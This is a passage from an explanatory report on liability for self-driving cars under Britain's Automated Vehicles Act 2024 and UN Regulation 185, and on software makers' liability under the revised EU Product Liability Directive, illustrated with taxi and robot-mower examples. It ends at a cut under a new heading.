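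Self-driving companies had some influence on the form of compliance notices. Five AI, a software developer, told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a regulator shouldn't order a particular repair, because the repair might make the car worse at something else. For instance, if a car hesitates when merging, the developer may prefer better sensors to new software. The Act lets the regulator describe the result it wants and leave the method to the company, which knows the engineering.

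The Law Commissions gave the example of using a redress notice when self-driving cars repeatedly misuse bus lanes. No bus passenger would lose enough to bring a claim, but the authorised entity could have to compensate passengers for their longer journeys. This gives it a reason to prevent small harms that would never reach a court. The Commissions didn't intend the notices for individual accident victims, since insurers would already have paid them.

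For a robotaxi company, suspension is likely to be the most powerful sanction. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so suspending it could stop the whole fleet from earning money. The company's loss would depend on its missed revenue rather than the severity of the injury, so after a minor crash it could far exceed the damages. The regulator might hesitate to suspend an authorisation, especially one covering cars that thousands of people own. It could more easily justify varying the authorisation, for example to exclude night driving.

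Suspension could also surprise owners. While it lasts, a person in the driving seat no longer counts as a user-in-charge and so loses the immunity, although the Act preserves that immunity for anyone who couldn't reasonably have known about the change.

### Who pays after a crash

The Commissions largely kept the compensation rules in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which they considered "good enough for now", according to New Law Journal. Under these rules, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the victim can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault.

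The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame. It can also refuse to pay an insured person whose injury resulted from his own failure to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still compensates an injured stranger, but it can then recover the money from the person who failed to install the update, as far as the policy allows. The 2018 Act therefore gives owners a financial reason to install the entity's safety updates.

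According to Hogan Lovells, the insurer may recover its payment from others, including drivers at fault and vehicle producers, but establishing the cause may be complex in practice. The main law for claims against producers is the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which imposes strict product liability but still requires the claimant to prove a defect.

That law predates downloadable software and was written with physical goods in mind. A car is plainly a product, so an insurer can argue that a car with dangerous software is defective and claim from the car maker. The insurer has a weaker claim against a separate company that supplied the software over the internet, because it is unclear whether software supplied that way is a product. Updates add another difficulty, because a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, whereas the authorised entity must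 keep the vehicle safe for as long as the authorisation lasts.

As a result, the company that answers to the regulator may not be the one that pays the damages. Suppose Britain had authorised the taxi that hit the cyclist to drive itself on wet streets, with the software company as the entity. The owner, as user-in-charge, would not be guilty of careless driving, and his insurer would pay the cyclist £100,000. The regulator could fine the software company, suspend the taxi's authorisation or order the company to correct the fault. But the insurer might find it easier to sue the car maker, which was only 10% to blame in that example, or might decide not to sue anyone.

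In the earlier example of a £2m accident, if insurers recovered their money from the software company in one case in four, the company would bear a quarter of the harm on average and would save £5,000 by skipping basic testing.

A regulatory sanction could make up the difference. Testing prevents three accidents in every hundred cases, so a sanction that cost the company a little over £167,000 per accident, about a twelfth of the harm, would make testing worthwhile. The British scheme could therefore produce a good deal of care with modest fines, provided that the regulator learned of most accidents and reliably acted on them. If it sanctioned only one accident in ten, each sanction would have to cost the company about £1.7m.

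Insurance premiums might also help. An insurer that can't recover its losses can charge more to cover cars that run the faulty software, and buyers may then choose a different car. This works only if the insurer can tell which system caused its losses. The Act allows the transport secretary to require entities to share information with insurers, which should make it easier to set premiums this way.

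### The review of product liability

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 law as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of technological progress, including AI. The consultation on the resulting proposals, which the Commission's *Product liability* page summarises, runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

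The Commission provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI systems, whether installed in a device or downloaded. It would clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. In some cases, a court could presume that a product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission also proposes a way to share the risk in cases where the evidence presents exceptional difficulties.

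These changes would benefit motor insurers as well as victims. A presumption of defect could make it worthwhile for an insurer to sue for £100,000 of damage even when it can't explain exactly how the software failed. The company that wrote the code would then be more likely to bear the cost of its mistakes.

However, the Commission's proposals would also make new groups of businesses potentially liable, including online marketplaces and the British representatives of foreign companies. This would give claimants more companies to sue instead of channelling liability to the authorised entity.

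Parliament would still have to pass any reform after the final report. The government expects the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027, so the first authorised entities will probably start work while insurers still rely on the 1987 law.

### Britain's roads in December 2026

The authorisation scheme is not yet running, so no company is yet an authorised self-driving entity. Since May 2026, however, companies have been able to apply under the Act for permits to run automated passenger services. A permit exempts the service from ordinary taxi, private hire and bus legislation. If the service resembles a taxi, the company first needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

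The best-known new service uses the older rules. In August, Ingham (2026) reported in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* that Transport for London had granted private hire licences to vehicles running software from Wayve, a British self-driving company. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the launch on 3 September. The one-year trial may use up to 15 vehicles, and the first are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Uber customers pay nothing extra and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve vehicle arrives.

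A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the driving. Under section 1 of the 2024 Act the cars aren't travelling autonomously, because a driver is monitoring them in order to intervene. Wayve (2026) nonetheless calls the trips "supervised autonomous rides", and The Irish Times headlined its article *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026).

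If one of these cars hit a cyclist today, the driver could face prosecution, even if the software had made the mistake and he had only a moment to correct it. The cyclist couldn't claim from the insurer under the 2018 Act, which covers only vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. She would have to show that the driver or someone else was at fault, or that a product was defective.

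To remove the driver under the full scheme, the companies would have to agree on their roles. Ford builds the car, Wayve supplies the driving software and Uber finds the passengers. Either Ford or Wayve could apply to be the authorised entity, or they could form a partnership to do so. A licensed operator, which could be one of the three or another company, would have to monitor each journey for problems.

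## Testing, monitoring and operating limits for self-driving cars

Before Ford or Wayve could remove the driver from a London taxi, the car would have to pass two official assessments. The first, *type approval*, checks a vehicle's technical safety before it goes on sale. The government plans to link it closely to a new UN regulation. The second is authorisation under the 2024 Act. The Department for Transport has asked companies how much evidence from the first should count towards the second.

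A UN vehicle standards forum voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation 185. This treaty procedure takes longer than the roughly one month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

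### Building the safety case

The regulation contains few fixed tests. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, as the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same approach in a parallel UN text.

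The safety case for the taxi that hit the cyclist might include the claim that the taxi turns left safely past cyclists on wet streets in daylight. The software company would have to explain why it believes this, then support the explanation with results from simulations, a test track and real roads.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main testing requirements. Foretellix sells testing software, so it benefits if the rules sound demanding, but the quoted paragraphs are fairly demanding. Manufacturers must test normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures of the car's own equipment. For the left turn, these could be a cyclist in plain view, a cyclist who swerves round a parked van, and a camera that fogs up halfway through. The tests must also include conditions at the edge of the operating limits, such as rain almost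 heavy enough to stop the taxi from driving itself.

The manufacturer must say how it measures *coverage*, meaning how completely its tests represent the conditions the car will meet, and what level it is aiming for. A large number of test miles alone doesn't satisfy these requirements. Assessors consider the simulation, track and road results together, so track tests can fill a gap in the simulations.

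Simulations are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but they may leave out what confuses the software. If simulated cyclists never look like reflections on a wet road, the taxi could pass ten thousand simulated turns and still hit a real cyclist. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. A company could do this by repeating a sample of the simulated turns on a track and comparing the results.

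Manufacturers also need an audited *safety management system*, the staff and procedures a company uses to find and handle risks throughout the product's life. It might specify which engineer can stop a release after a bad test and who must read crash reports five years after launch. The Department for Transport has suggested that British entities could use one to prove their competence.

A manufacturer would have to do all this even if it never paid for a crash. Liability matters more for the choices the regulation leaves open. The manufacturer proposes its own measure of coverage and target, and an assessor may not know which rare situations are missing. A company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to look for those situations, while one that expects insurers to cover the cost can save money by choosing a target just high enough to pass.

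### How safe the car must be

The UN regulation asks for driving at least as safe as that of a "competent and careful" human. Britain proposes almost the same wording in the government's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), published on 17 June. The draft contains ten principles:

1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
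3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
7. Interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate.

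Under the tenth principle, evidence that compares a self-driving car with human drivers should use similar places and conditions, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company couldn't show that its taxi was safe enough for London by comparing it with distracted drivers in Phoenix.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But some respondents to an earlier consultation thought that being as safe as a careful and competent driver was too low a standard for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that adopting one would make Britain's approach inconsistent with the UN's. The government agreed with the companies, partly because it expected a higher standard to delay cars that would improve road safety.

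It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British services will be too small to produce reliable statistics. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. Fifteen taxis each driving 100 miles a day would take about 365 years to cover that distance, so a year without a death would provide almost no evidence about their safety.

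Larger fleets can provide better evidence. The consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. These results are encouraging, but they concern one company on American roads, and the government accepts that they may not apply to others.

The standard is a minimum, so any further improvement depends on the company's own incentives. Suppose a fleet already meets the standard and has nine injury crashes a year, and better software could reduce that to five. If each crash costs £100,000, the software would save £400,000 a year. A company that bore the full cost of the crashes would pay up to that amount for the software. If insurers recovered their money from the company in only one case in four, the software would be worth only £100,000 a year to the company.

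### Watching the cars in use

Some faults will appear only after the cars are on the road. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems and to report to the approval authority, which in Britain is the Vehicle Certification Agency. The draft that the Department for Transport described had three kinds of report: an initial notification of a serious event, a short-term report and a periodic report. The transport secretary must separately publish an annual assessment of Britain's self-driving vehicles.

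Each car also needs a recorder. For routine events, such as a person touching the brake, it stores a short, timestamped text entry. After a collision or similar event, it would probably also have to keep sensor data and records of the car's movements and of the acceleration, braking and steering the software requested. This data could help an investigator tell whether the taxi failed to detect the cyclist or detected her but braked too late.

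UN guidelines don't specify how long anyone must keep the data. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed 39 months, which covers the three years people normally have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the records. The government is still considering this proposal. Storage costs money and uses energy, and location records could reveal where people have been.

Which data the company keeps matters as much as how long it keeps it. The Commissions' proposal focused on detected collisions and on when the system started and stopped driving. An insurer could learn from those records whether the software or the person was in control, but not what went wrong. If the company could delete the sensor data after a few months, the insurer might not be able to prove a defect.

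Finding a fault is useful only if the authorized entity can afford to correct it. The Department for Transport wants these entities to have enough money for software and security updates throughout a vehicle's life.

The cost of maintaining a self-driving system could outlast the income from selling it. Suppose a small company sells 1,000 systems for £3,000 each and spends £1m a year on the engineers who maintain them. The £3m would last three years, while many of the cars would last more than ten. The company would need new sales, subscriptions or a reserve to keep maintaining the systems. If it ran out of money, it could ask the transport secretary to withdraw the authorisation. This would keep unsafe software off the road, but the owners would lose a feature they had paid for.

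One faulty update can affect thousands of cars at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the next version of the UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would require approval authorities to enter details of corrective action in a shared database within 14 days. Other countries could then learn about a fault before it caused a crash on their own roads.

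### Limiting where the car may drive

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorisation to state where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, for instance in one part of London except during snow. The government may also require the car to recognise when it is outside these limits, because passengers can't always judge whether rain has become too heavy for the sensors.

Narrower operating limits reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a company plans to run its cars on four types of road, in three kinds of weather, by day and night. That makes 24 combinations, each of which needs tests of normal driving, critical situations and equipment failures. If the company excludes night driving and heavy rain, only eight combinations remain. Liability can encourage a company worried about crashes at night either to test its cars more thoroughly after dark or to stop running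 them then.

If the company later wants to expand, the Act lets the transport secretary change its authorisation only to one that he or she could grant from scratch. Permission to drive at night, for example, would require evidence about driving at night.

The Department for Transport is still working out which software updates should need reauthorisation. If every update needed it, a company might have to wait weeks to correct a dangerous mistake, but if none did, the software on the road could eventually have little in common with the software that officials assessed. A sensible rule would probably depend on what the update changes, since an improved map of one junction needs less scrutiny than a new system for recognising cyclists.

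The regulator can suspend a company's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, but procedural safeguards limit this power. Under the ordinary procedure in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must first explain the reasons and consider the company's reply. The company can then appeal on several grounds, including that the infraction never occurred or that the decision was unreasonable.

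The Department for Transport expects officials to try advice and warnings before formal sanctions, and to consider how serious an event was and whether it had happened before. A company therefore has little reason to fear suspension if one car briefly stops on a pedestrian crossing, but much more reason to act if the same mistake appears across its fleet.

### Handing control to a person

UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated motorway driving, gives the person in the driving seat at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover alert. If they don't, the car must stop safely.

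During a ten-second handover, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. The software has to keep driving safely for that whole distance, so it can't use a handover to deal with a child who has just run into the road. It needs to predict most handovers from information it has in advance, such as the end of the mapped motorway or a report of fog.

The British Act sets no fixed period for a person to take over driving, and the draft of Regulation 185 left the manufacturer to justify one in its safety case. The right period depends on what the person is doing. Someone using the car's built-in screen can respond sooner than someone who has fallen asleep, so the Department for Transport would require people in charge to stay awake. The screen would switch off automatically when the car signalled them to take over, and using a hand-held phone would remain illegal.

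Because the handover also moves legal responsibility to the person in the seat, the company could reduce its own liability by handing over when the road is most dangerous. Suppose the software handles heavy rain slightly worse than an alert human would, but much better than someone who was watching a film ten seconds earlier. The safest choice might be to continue slowly or stop, but the company has an incentive to hand over instead.

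British law limits a company's ability to shift liability by handing control back to the person in the car. It requires that the person be given enough time to prepare to take over, and it protects people who take over too late to prevent an offence. The car's data recorder could also help if it logged every handover request, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted. A regulator could then see whether a company's cars repeatedly requested handovers in the rain.

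### Mercedes and Tesla

In 2022 Mercedes began selling a system in Germany called Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road in traffic jams. It worked only on suitable motorways, in good conditions and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while drivers used it as intended. German law still made the vehicle's keeper liable to victims, so an insurer would usually pay first.

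Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes on a much wider range of roads, including city streets. The driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to intervene, and remains responsible for the car.

| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Suitable motorways, at low to moderate speeds | Most kinds of road |
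| What the person does | May look away, but must take over when asked | Watches the road and intervenes |
| Who is responsible for the driving | Mercedes, within the operating limits | The driver |

The timing of Drive Pilot's speed increases partly supports the idea that legal responsibility made Mercedes cautious and its absence made Tesla bold. When Drive Pilot went on sale, Regulation 157 imposed the 60 km/h limit, so the first version shows little about liability. From January 2023 the regulation allowed up to 130 km/h, yet Mercedes kept Drive Pilot at 60 for about two more years and then raised the limit only to 95. Fear of liability could explain why Mercedes stayed below the legal limit, but its sensors or the cost of testing could explain it equally well.

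Operating limits may also affect whether a company accepts liability. Slow motorway traffic with no pedestrians nearby seldom produces fatal crashes, so Mercedes could promise to take responsibility at fairly low cost. It might have refused to make the same promise for city streets.

Narrow limits also made the product harder to sell. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it launched in January 2026, and German press reports blamed weak demand and high costs. Holzer reports in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* that the company wants to offer the new S-Class as a basis for robotaxis, whose operators may have more use for expensive equipment than a driver who is only occasionally stuck in traffic.

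Tesla's approach hasn't protected it from liability. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, in a Model S in Florida. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

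In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site, reports that Tesla must pay about $243m, made up of $43m in compensation and $200m in *punitive damages*, which a court adds to punish a defendant.

Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have borne a third of the victims' loss of about $130m, slightly less than the share that made basic testing worthwhile in the earlier taxi example. The punitive damages raised its liability to almost twice the full loss. A company that expected such a verdict after every crash would have more than enough reason to test its system and check that drivers were paying attention. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and one large award doesn't show how often Tesla will have to pay.

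The award may also shrink on appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel it or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. That limit would leave Tesla owing about $172m, still more than the victims' whole loss. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March, though its sponsor could introduce it again.

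Regulation gives companies a separate reason to keep a human supervisor. Regulation 185 doesn't cover driver-assistance systems, which have their own UN rules, so a company that keeps the driver responsible doesn't need a Regulation 185 safety case or, in Britain, an authorised entity. Stricter rules for self-driving cars could therefore persuade some companies to sell supervised systems for longer, even though people are poor at supervising them.

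A carmaker's marketers want buyers to believe that its system can do a great deal, while its lawyers want drivers to remember that they must supervise it. Buyers are suing Tesla, saying it exaggerated its cars' ability to drive themselves, and Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla has asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. Such a case can lead a company to change its advertising without changing its software, because the buyers are complaining about what they paid for, not about a crash.

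### Waiting for the first British authorisation

Britain still has no authorised self-driving vehicles, so nobody can measure whether having an authorised entity makes cars safer. The transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, which were still a draft in June 2026.

The effect of concentrating liability in one entity will remain difficult to measure after the first authorisations. UN Regulation 185, the British safety principles and the entity's responsibilities will all apply to the same cars, so any of them could explain a low crash rate. Researchers could compare British cars with similar ones in countries that apply the regulation but have no authorised entity. They would learn most by comparing cars with the same software and similar operating limits, and by checking how quickly each company corrected the same fault.

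## Software makers under the revised EU product liability rules

The EU revised its product liability rules in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. The rules apply after a product has hurt somebody, and they let the victim claim from several of the companies that made or imported it. Under Britain's scheme, by contrast, one company takes responsibility for a self-driving car before it reaches the road. The EU rules cover kettles and phone apps as well as cars, so they affect far more software companies than the British scheme.

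A directive requires EU countries to pass laws with a given content. Countries may not make these particular rules stricter or milder, except on a few points where the text allows it. The new laws are to cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

### When software is defective

The revised EU rules treat software as a product, which lawyers used to argue about. This applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and even if a business gives it away. AI systems count as software. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has another firm make it, or sells it under their own name.

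Information isn't a product under the revised rules, so an e-book that describes a poisonous mushroom as edible isn't a defective product. An app that makes the same mistake when identifying a mushroom from a photograph probably could be. Courts may find it harder to classify a chatbot that recommends the mushroom, because the chatbot is software and its answer is information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how it works with other devices, whether it can keep learning after sale and whether it meets cybersecurity rules. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a user's lapse of concentration or the way children behave around machines. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker gains little from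 listing every danger in the manual.

A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a program are identical, so a maker that loses one case over version 4.2 could face claims from everyone else harmed by that version.

The directive does not make any company pay for harm caused by a product that is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. It therefore gives a taxi company much less reason to keep its cars off the road at night than strict liability does in Shavell's model.

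Free and open-source software, which anyone may use, read, change and pass on, is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software ends the exemption, and so does asking for users' personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian who works in communications and builds his own software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify.

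A company that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. In this one situation, the EU rules come close to concentrating liability, because they place it on the company that chose the component and earns money from it.

### Which losses count

Only people can claim, not companies, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. They can claim for three kinds of loss:

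- death and injury, including psychological harm that medicine recognises
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner uses the data for work.

The new rules remove the €500 deduction from compensation for property damage. Victims can claim for lost data only if the loss costs them money, so someone who can restore her photographs from a free backup has no claim.

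The directive doesn't create liability for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may apply to them. The maker of an accounting program that wipes a firm's books therefore isn't liable under these rules. A rare bug that injures a child exposes a software company to more liability under the directive than a common one that only costs its business customers money, and those customers have to rely on their contracts.

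### Manufacturer's control

Under the 1985 rules, as in Britain, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence suits a product the maker doesn't alter after sale, such as a kettle, but it would excuse many of the most important mistakes in a product that receives new software every month.

The revised directive keeps the defence but removes it for some defects that arise within the *manufacturer's control*. In the European Union's definition, a maker has control if it changes the product itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else's change. It also has control if it is able to supply software updates, directly or through another company. A court would work through a late defect in roughly these steps:

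1. Find out when the defect arose. If the product was already defective when it went on the market, the maker can't use this defence and control doesn't matter.
2. If the defect arose later, find the cause. The maker may lose the defence if the cause was software (including an update), the lack of an update needed for safety, a connected service, or a substantial modification.
3. Decide whether that cause was within the maker's control. If it wasn't, the maker has its defence back.
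4. Check the date. A victim must normally start a case within ten years of the product's reaching the market, or within 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

A software maker that sends out an update that makes a safe product dangerous is liable much as if it had sold the product that way. The same applies if it lets another company send the update.

Under the directive, a maker is liable for harm that results from its failure to supply a necessary safety update that was within its control, although the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. Suppose researchers discover in 2029 that a stranger can take over a robot mower by radio. If the maker can still update its mowers, it has to fix the flaw or pay for the injuries. If it supplies the update and an owner doesn't install it, the maker may not be liable, because installation may be beyond its control.

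The directive uses the term *related service* for a digital service that a product needs for at least one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If the maker provides or authorises the service, the law treats it as a component of the product. Internet access doesn't count as a related service, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

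A *substantial modification* is a change that product safety law treats as substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. An unplanned update that lets a mower clear snow would probably qualify. A change that results from an AI system's continued learning might also qualify. The modified product counts as new, so the ten-year period starts again.

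Someone who makes such a change outside the maker's control, and then sells the product or puts it into commercial service, legally becomes its manufacturer. That person can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the change didn't affect. A hobbyist who alters a mower for his own lawn doesn't become a manufacturer, and neither does a repairer who only restores a product to working order.

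A maker doesn't consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible to connect one, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. But a television maker that presents a video app as part of the television is liable for the app's defects alongside the app's maker, even if the buyer has to download the app from another company's website.

A maker also isn't liable if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. If the product stays within the maker's control, the relevant time includes the period of control. Suppose nobody could have found a flaw in 2027, but a research paper describes it in 2029. A maker that still controls the product would probably lose this defence in 2029, so it has a reason to keep reading the research after the product has shipped.

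### A faulty update to a robot mower

A family buys a robot mower in 2027. Its maker wrote the steering software but bought the vision model, the AI that recognises objects in the camera image, from a software company with 30 employees. For a year the mower stops for feet, pets and toys. Then the software company updates the model, and the mower maker sends the update to 20,000 mowers overnight. The new version mistakes bare feet for pale stones. The family's mower injures a guest asleep on the lawn, runs over her laptop and falls into the pond.

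| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The guest's medical bills and lost earnings | €39,000 | Yes |
| Her laptop, which she uses privately and for work | €1,000 | Yes |
| Work files on the laptop | €500 | No, because she uses the data for work |
| The mower | €2,000 | No, because it is the defective product |

The family can't recover the price of the mower from the software company either, because the directive also excludes damage that a component does to the product containing it. They may have a claim against the shop under the contract of sale.

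The guest can claim her €40,000 from the mower maker. The mower was safe when the family bought it, but that is no defense for the maker, because it sent out the update itself. She can also claim from the software company, because its component made the mower defective. The software company would not be liable if the defect was due to the mower's design or the maker's instructions, for instance if the maker had insisted on a smaller model that would run on a cheaper chip.

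The two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the guest can claim the full €40,000 from either. Neither company can reduce her claim by blaming an outsider. If a hacker had exploited a security hole that made the mower defective, the companies would still owe her the full amount. Her own carelessness could reduce what they owe.

If the mower maker is in Shenzhen, the guest can also claim from the importer and from the maker's *authorised representative*, a person or company in the EU that acts for it under a written mandate. If neither exists in the EU, she can claim from a *fulfilment service provider*, a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product. The shop is liable only if the guest can't identify any of these companies in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Online marketplaces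 are in the same position as the shop if they lead buyers to think they are the seller.

The defendant in such a case may be a warehouse company that knows nothing about vision models and can't correct one. But it can refuse to handle mowers from makers it distrusts, or require proof of insurance, so its liability may still improve safety indirectly.

The European Union calls this ordering of defendants "channelling liability", but the phrase has a looser meaning here than in nuclear law. The importer is liable alongside the maker, and the maker's suppliers remain liable too. The directive doesn't apply to nuclear accidents where international treaties already cover the damage.

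### What the companies can agree between themselves

After paying the guest, the mower maker can try to recover the money from the software company under national law. If a court would put 75% of the blame on the software company and 25% on the mower maker, the mower maker might recover 75% of what it paid, unless their contract divides the cost differently. The contract can't limit what the guest may claim, and national law can't cap the amount.

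The directive lets a manufacturer agree to give up its recourse against a small software supplier, meaning one that had fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10m when it put the component on the market. The EU wanted to support innovation by small software firms, and reasoned that the maker of the whole product is liable for its components anyway. The law firm Covington reported in June 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary.

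| Contract | If the guest claims from the mower maker | If she claims from the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about recourse | Mower maker bears €10,000, software company €30,000 | The same |
| Mower maker gives up recourse | Mower maker bears €40,000 | Mower maker bears €10,000, software company €30,000 |
| Companies agree that the guest can't claim | No effect on her claim | No effect on her claim |

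The second row is odd because who finally pays could depend on which company the guest claims against. Giving up recourse stops the mower maker from claiming against its supplier, but doesn't by itself oblige the maker to reimburse the supplier. A well-advised supplier would also ask for a promise of reimbursement.

### Likely effects on engineering

The directive doesn't yet apply to any products, so the effects described here are inferred from its text, not observed. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates and to document when support will end. It is reasonable to guess that careful companies will do this, but the advice isn't evidence that they have.

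The effect on testing depends on how the companies divide the cost of any harm. Suppose the vision update brings €100,000 of expected harm across all 20,000 mowers. The software company could test it on thousands of pictures of feet for €24,000, which would prevent €60,000 of that harm. The mower maker could send the update to 200 mowers first and wait a week, which would cost €10,000 and prevent another €20,000. Both precautions would prevent more harm than they cost. The software company will run the tests if it bears more than 40% of the harm, and the mower maker will delay the full release if it bears more than half.

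With the 75/25 split, the software company tests and the mower maker sends the update to everyone at once. The total expected cost is €64,000, compared with €54,000 if the mower maker had also done a trial release. A 45/55 split would give both companies enough reason to take precautions, but a court that divides damages by blame would arrive at it only by luck. The court could do better by increasing the mower maker's share specifically for skipping the trial release, if the court knew such a release was possible.

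If the mower maker has given up its recourse against the software company and every victim claims from the mower maker, it pays for all the harm. The two companies have in effect concentrated liability by contract. The mower maker will then run the trial release, and it has good reason to pay the software company €24,000 for the tests. But if it can't check whether the software company ran them, the tests may not happen, and the total would then rise to €90,000.

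Software makers have a stronger incentive to patch than under the old rules, because a maker that can send a safety update and doesn't may have to pay for the resulting harm. They also have one less reason to hesitate, since under the directive, releasing a better version doesn't on its own prove that the earlier version was defective.

But the incentive weakens as the ten-year liability period runs out. An ordinary update doesn't restart the period, but a substantial modification does, so a maker might avoid updates large enough to count as one. A maker that wanted to end its responsibility early could also shut down its update server and argue that it no longer had control. A court might answer that buyers expect a mower to last beyond the shutdown, and that one without safety updates was defective from the start.

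Record-keeping should become more valuable to makers. A company has to prove its own defences, so a mower maker that wants to blame an owner's home-made software will need to know which version the machine was running. Camera records could also help it recover money from the vision model's supplier. Where the law already requires a product to record its operation, a court will presume that a product without the means to do so is defective. Because a claim can arrive ten years after sale, a cautious maker might keep some records far longer than the 39 months proposed for self-driving cars in Britain, though those records could also help a claimant.

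Makers might also lock their products so that owners and independent repairers can't change the software. Under the directive, a maker doesn't authorise a modification merely by leaving it technically possible, so makers have less reason to lock their products. But they still have to prove that a modification caused the defect, which is easier if nobody can change the software unnoticed.

The definition of control also leaves some doubt. It includes the ability to supply updates, so a victim could argue that a maker that can still update an altered mower still controls it. The directive's explanatory text suggests otherwise, since it assigns liability for modifications made outside the maker's control to whoever made them. Until a court decides, a cautious maker may prefer to lock its mowers against modification.

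Restrictions on learning seem more likely. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A maker of robotic mowers could let them learn the shape of a lawn while preventing them from changing how they recognise people.

Researchers measuring these effects will have to separate them from those of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) describes the Act's reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026. Makers of digital products must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a security hole, and a full notification within 72 hours. If mower makers start monitoring their machines more closely this winter, they may be doing so because of the Act rather than the liability rules.

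### Which countries are ready

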